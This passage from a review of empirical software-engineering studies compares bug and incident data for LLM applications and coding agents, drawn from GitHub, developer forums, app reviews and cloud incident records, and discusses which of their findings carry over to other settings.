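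Cai and colleagues found slightly more model problems than configuration and connection problems. However, they counted problems with incompatible components separately, and reclassifying only six of those as configuration and connection problems would reverse the order.

Islam and colleagues defined "model bugs" narrowly as asking a model to do something it cannot do, such as asking a chat model to generate an image. A broader definition would raise their figures of 6% and 2%.

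When Chen and colleagues filtered 18,161 bug reports, they found that 6,873 (38%) had no call to a model in the steps for reproducing the problem. Many of these reports involved failed installations or missing modules. The share without a model call was 61% in Codex but only 17% in LangChain. Of the issues that passed every filter, only 8.4% depended on a particular reply from the model, but the rest can't all be counted as integration faults.

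These studies do not independently confirm one another, because they draw on some of the same projects. Codex and Gemini CLI appear in two of the collections, and LangChain appears in several. The studies also share a bias towards failures that stop people working. Zhang and colleagues found 4.8 times as many integration, environment and configuration faults as model faults. If users were about five times as likely to report those faults as model faults, the two kinds would be about equally common in use.

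The agreement is therefore good evidence about what people report to open-source projects. It is much weaker evidence about what goes wrong most often.

### Developer forums

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 29,057 posts from OpenAI's developer forum, covering February 2021 to June 2024, for *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers*. They drew a random sample of 2,364 and sorted the relevant posts into 26 categories. Two annotators developed the categories using 70% of the sample and labelled the rest independently. They could assign a post to several categories, whereas Cai and colleagues recorded only the first problem in each issue.

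The challenges developers raise on the OpenAI forum include prompt design, token limits, integration with other applications, hallucinations, results they can't reproduce and the cost of API calls. Because OpenAI hosts the models, the forum provides little evidence about damaged checkpoints or full GPU memory. Chen, Gao and colleagues also found problems with prompts, hallucination and reproducibility when they applied their method to GitHub issues about other models, including Llama and Gemini, so these problems are not limited to one company or website.

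The forum's response times are hard to compare with those on GitHub. The average wait for a first reply was at least 147 hours, or about six days, and 54% of questions got fewer than three replies. Only 8.98% had an accepted answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the questions are difficult, but people who have solved their problem may not return to mark an answer as accepted, so the other 91% include an unknown number of solved problems.

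*Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (2024) compares two forums directly.

The researchers identified nine kinds of challenge on Stack Overflow and 17 on the OpenAI forum. These include ordinary software problems, such as API errors and managing the environment, as well as fine-tuning and agents' use of tools. The number of categories depends partly on how finely researchers divide the posts, so the higher count for the OpenAI forum doesn't mean its users have more failures.

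Islam and colleagues provide a better test of whether shares transfer, because they applied the same labels to both Stack Overflow and GitHub.

| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logic | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| API | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Configuration | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Wrong arguments | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Model | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Parsing | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Initialization | 2.6% | 10.7% |

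The same three types of bug are the most common on both sites. Initialization bugs rank tenth on Stack Overflow but fourth on GitHub, where parsing bugs almost disappear, at 0.5%. The GitHub percentages fit a total of about 215 bugs, so 0.5% is a single bug. Islam and colleagues suggest that parsing and model bugs arise while developers are first building an agent, and that the GitHub bugs come from systems that already work. If so, a team starting a new project can expect more parsing bugs than the GitHub figures imply.

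### App reviews and incident records

People who use phone apps may never visit a GitHub tracker, but they can leave a review. *My AI is Lying to Me* examines reviews of AI mobile apps in which users complain of hallucination, and argues that laboratory tests may miss some of the problems everyday users encounter. Such reviews fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that people complain about hallucinations outside GitHub. But they can't show how often the apps give false answers, because review sites don't record answers that were correct or that nobody questioned.

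Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied failures from the model host's side in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, which analyses incidents inside Microsoft's LLM services. They tested their categories on 156 high-severity incidents, with agreement (kappa) of about 0.89, and examined April to June 2025 in more detail. About 60% of incidents were inference engine failures, and about 40% of those were timeouts, so engine timeouts were roughly a quarter of all incidents.

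These results fit the pattern in the issue trackers, where the software around the model causes most of the reported problems. But the researchers selected incidents by severity, and a false answer to one customer would be unlikely to qualify. A service can also have no serious incidents even if its model regularly invents facts.

Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents, whereas GitHub issues are usually filed because a person noticed a problem. Only about 28% of the incidents needed a hotfix, an urgent change to the software. In many other cases, engineers redirected traffic, rebalanced the machines or added capacity. A user of a coding tool would see such an incident only as an error or a delay. Zhang and colleagues counted 403 bugs that produced an API error message and 124 in which a connection failed or timed out. Some of these may have begun as incidents at a provider.

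Incident times in cloud services would be a poor guide to how long issues take to close on GitHub. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which compares generative AI incidents with those in other cloud services, builds on earlier work that measured time to mitigation. An incident is mitigated once the service works again, even if engineers still have to repair the underlying fault.

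### How quickly the data age

Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied projects from a dataset collected on 10 July 2023. Only 19 of the 915 challenges (2.1%) concerned prompts and command lines, and 18 (2.0%) concerned calls to a hosted model. API and integration errors alone make up 21.4% of the coding-tool bugs, which run to December 2025. This difference is only partly due to age, because the older dataset covers projects that reuse downloadable models, many of them for images, while the coding tools normally depend on a hosted model.

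Yu and colleagues used issues from before 23 April 2025. A model too large for a GPU's memory will still fail to load, but more specific errors can disappear quickly. The error caused by the missing fp8 type, for example, disappeared once Hugging Face added the type to its library.

The mix of bug types can change within a couple of years, even on one site. Among the LangChain bugs that Islam and colleagues examined, API misuse and limitations rose from 25.2% in 2023 to 29.9% in 2025. Posts about agent bugs peaked in 2023 and then declined. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including better frameworks and developers asking ChatGPT instead of posting. If developers now take their simple questions to an AI model, the remaining posts will overrepresent difficult problems. The paper gives March 2025 as the end of data collection but also mentions posts from 2026, so the apparent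 fall in 2025 may partly reflect an incomplete year.

The newest collection, by Chen and colleagues, runs to April 2026. It contains 8,523 Codex issues, compared with 3,883 in the data Zhang and colleagues collected about four months earlier. The total for Gemini CLI rose from 7,988 to 12,662. The two studies may have treated open issues differently, but if the totals are comparable, more than half of the Codex issues arrived after the earlier study ended. Some of the data in the newest collection is older, though, including failures of old LangChain parsers.

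### Issues and fixes written by AI

Some of the growth may come from issue reports that AI models write for people. None of the issue studies compared here counts these reports separately, and doing so would be difficult. Chen and colleagues excluded bots when they classified the actions of users and developers, but a person can paste an AI-written report into an issue under their own name.

Such reports could change the counts in either direction. A coding agent can attach logs and steps to reproduce a failure, which might bring more silent errors into the trackers. It can also produce many versions of the same complaint. Suppose a tracker has 100 reports of crashes and 20 of wrong answers, and AI helps users file another 40 reports of wrong answers. Wrong answers then rise from 17% to 38% of the reports, although the application is no less accurate.

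Chen and colleagues counted a change to the harness only if a pull request from a non-bot account was merged. If a project lets coding agents submit fixes under a bot account, this rule would miss those fixes, and developers would seem to be repairing fewer bugs.

Islam and colleagues cite an older test by Rahardja and others in which three early coding agents resolved between 0.67% and 3.33% of issues in agent software, compared with 18% to 32% of issues in traditional software. Much stronger agents have since replaced these three, so the percentages are out of date. We don't know whether agent software is still harder to repair than other software.

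Writing fixes faster may not shorten closing times much. In the invented history of issue 10, writing the fix took one of the 29 days. An agent that wrote it instantly would save about 3% of the total unless it also shortened the waiting, diagnosis or review.

AI can also make closing times look longer. Suppose a project has closed 100 issues after a mean of 10 days and has 50 more that have been open for 400 days. A maintainer then uses an agent to check and close all 50 in one afternoon. The mean closing time jumps to:

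(100 × 10 + 50 × 400) / 150 = 140 days

When a project starts clearing its backlog faster, a study of closed issues would suggest that it has slowed down, because the old issues it closes had been open for a long time. This can happen on a large scale. Next.js maintainers closed 1,462 issues in a clean-up in August 2026, and most must have been opened earlier, since only about 36 new issues arrived each week. A comparison of closing times before and after that month would need to separate the clean-up from ordinary repairs.

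### Which claims transfer

The findings about which kinds of failure occur are the most likely to hold elsewhere. Prompt problems and hallucinations appear on both GitHub and OpenAI's forum, and with models from several companies. Many of the other failures follow from how the software works, so any application with the same parts can have them. A company that only calls a hosted model can ignore damaged checkpoints, but it still has to handle timeouts and replies that its program can't parse.

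The exact percentages are a poor guide to other applications. The share of bugs attributed to model behaviour ranges from 6.8% to 15.4% across three similar coding tools, even though the same researchers labelled the bugs for all three. A different kind of application could easily fall outside that range. A team deciding where to spend its time would learn more from a sample of its own failure reports than from any published percentage.

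Rankings of fault categories are reliable only when the categories are broad and the gaps between them are large. Integration, environment and configuration faults will probably outnumber model faults in reports to other open-source projects. Categories ranked next to each other can change order when the weighting or the website changes, and none of these rankings shows which failures are most common among people who don't report them.

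Closing times are the findings least likely to hold elsewhere. They depend on a project's staff, bots and backlog, so there is no good reason to expect the 40-day mean for model-related issues in 27 Python projects to apply to a company's help desk. The direction of the difference in closing time between model-related and other issues is more reliable, because it was the same in both matched studies. But both studies mostly predate coding agents, so even that result needs checking on newer data.
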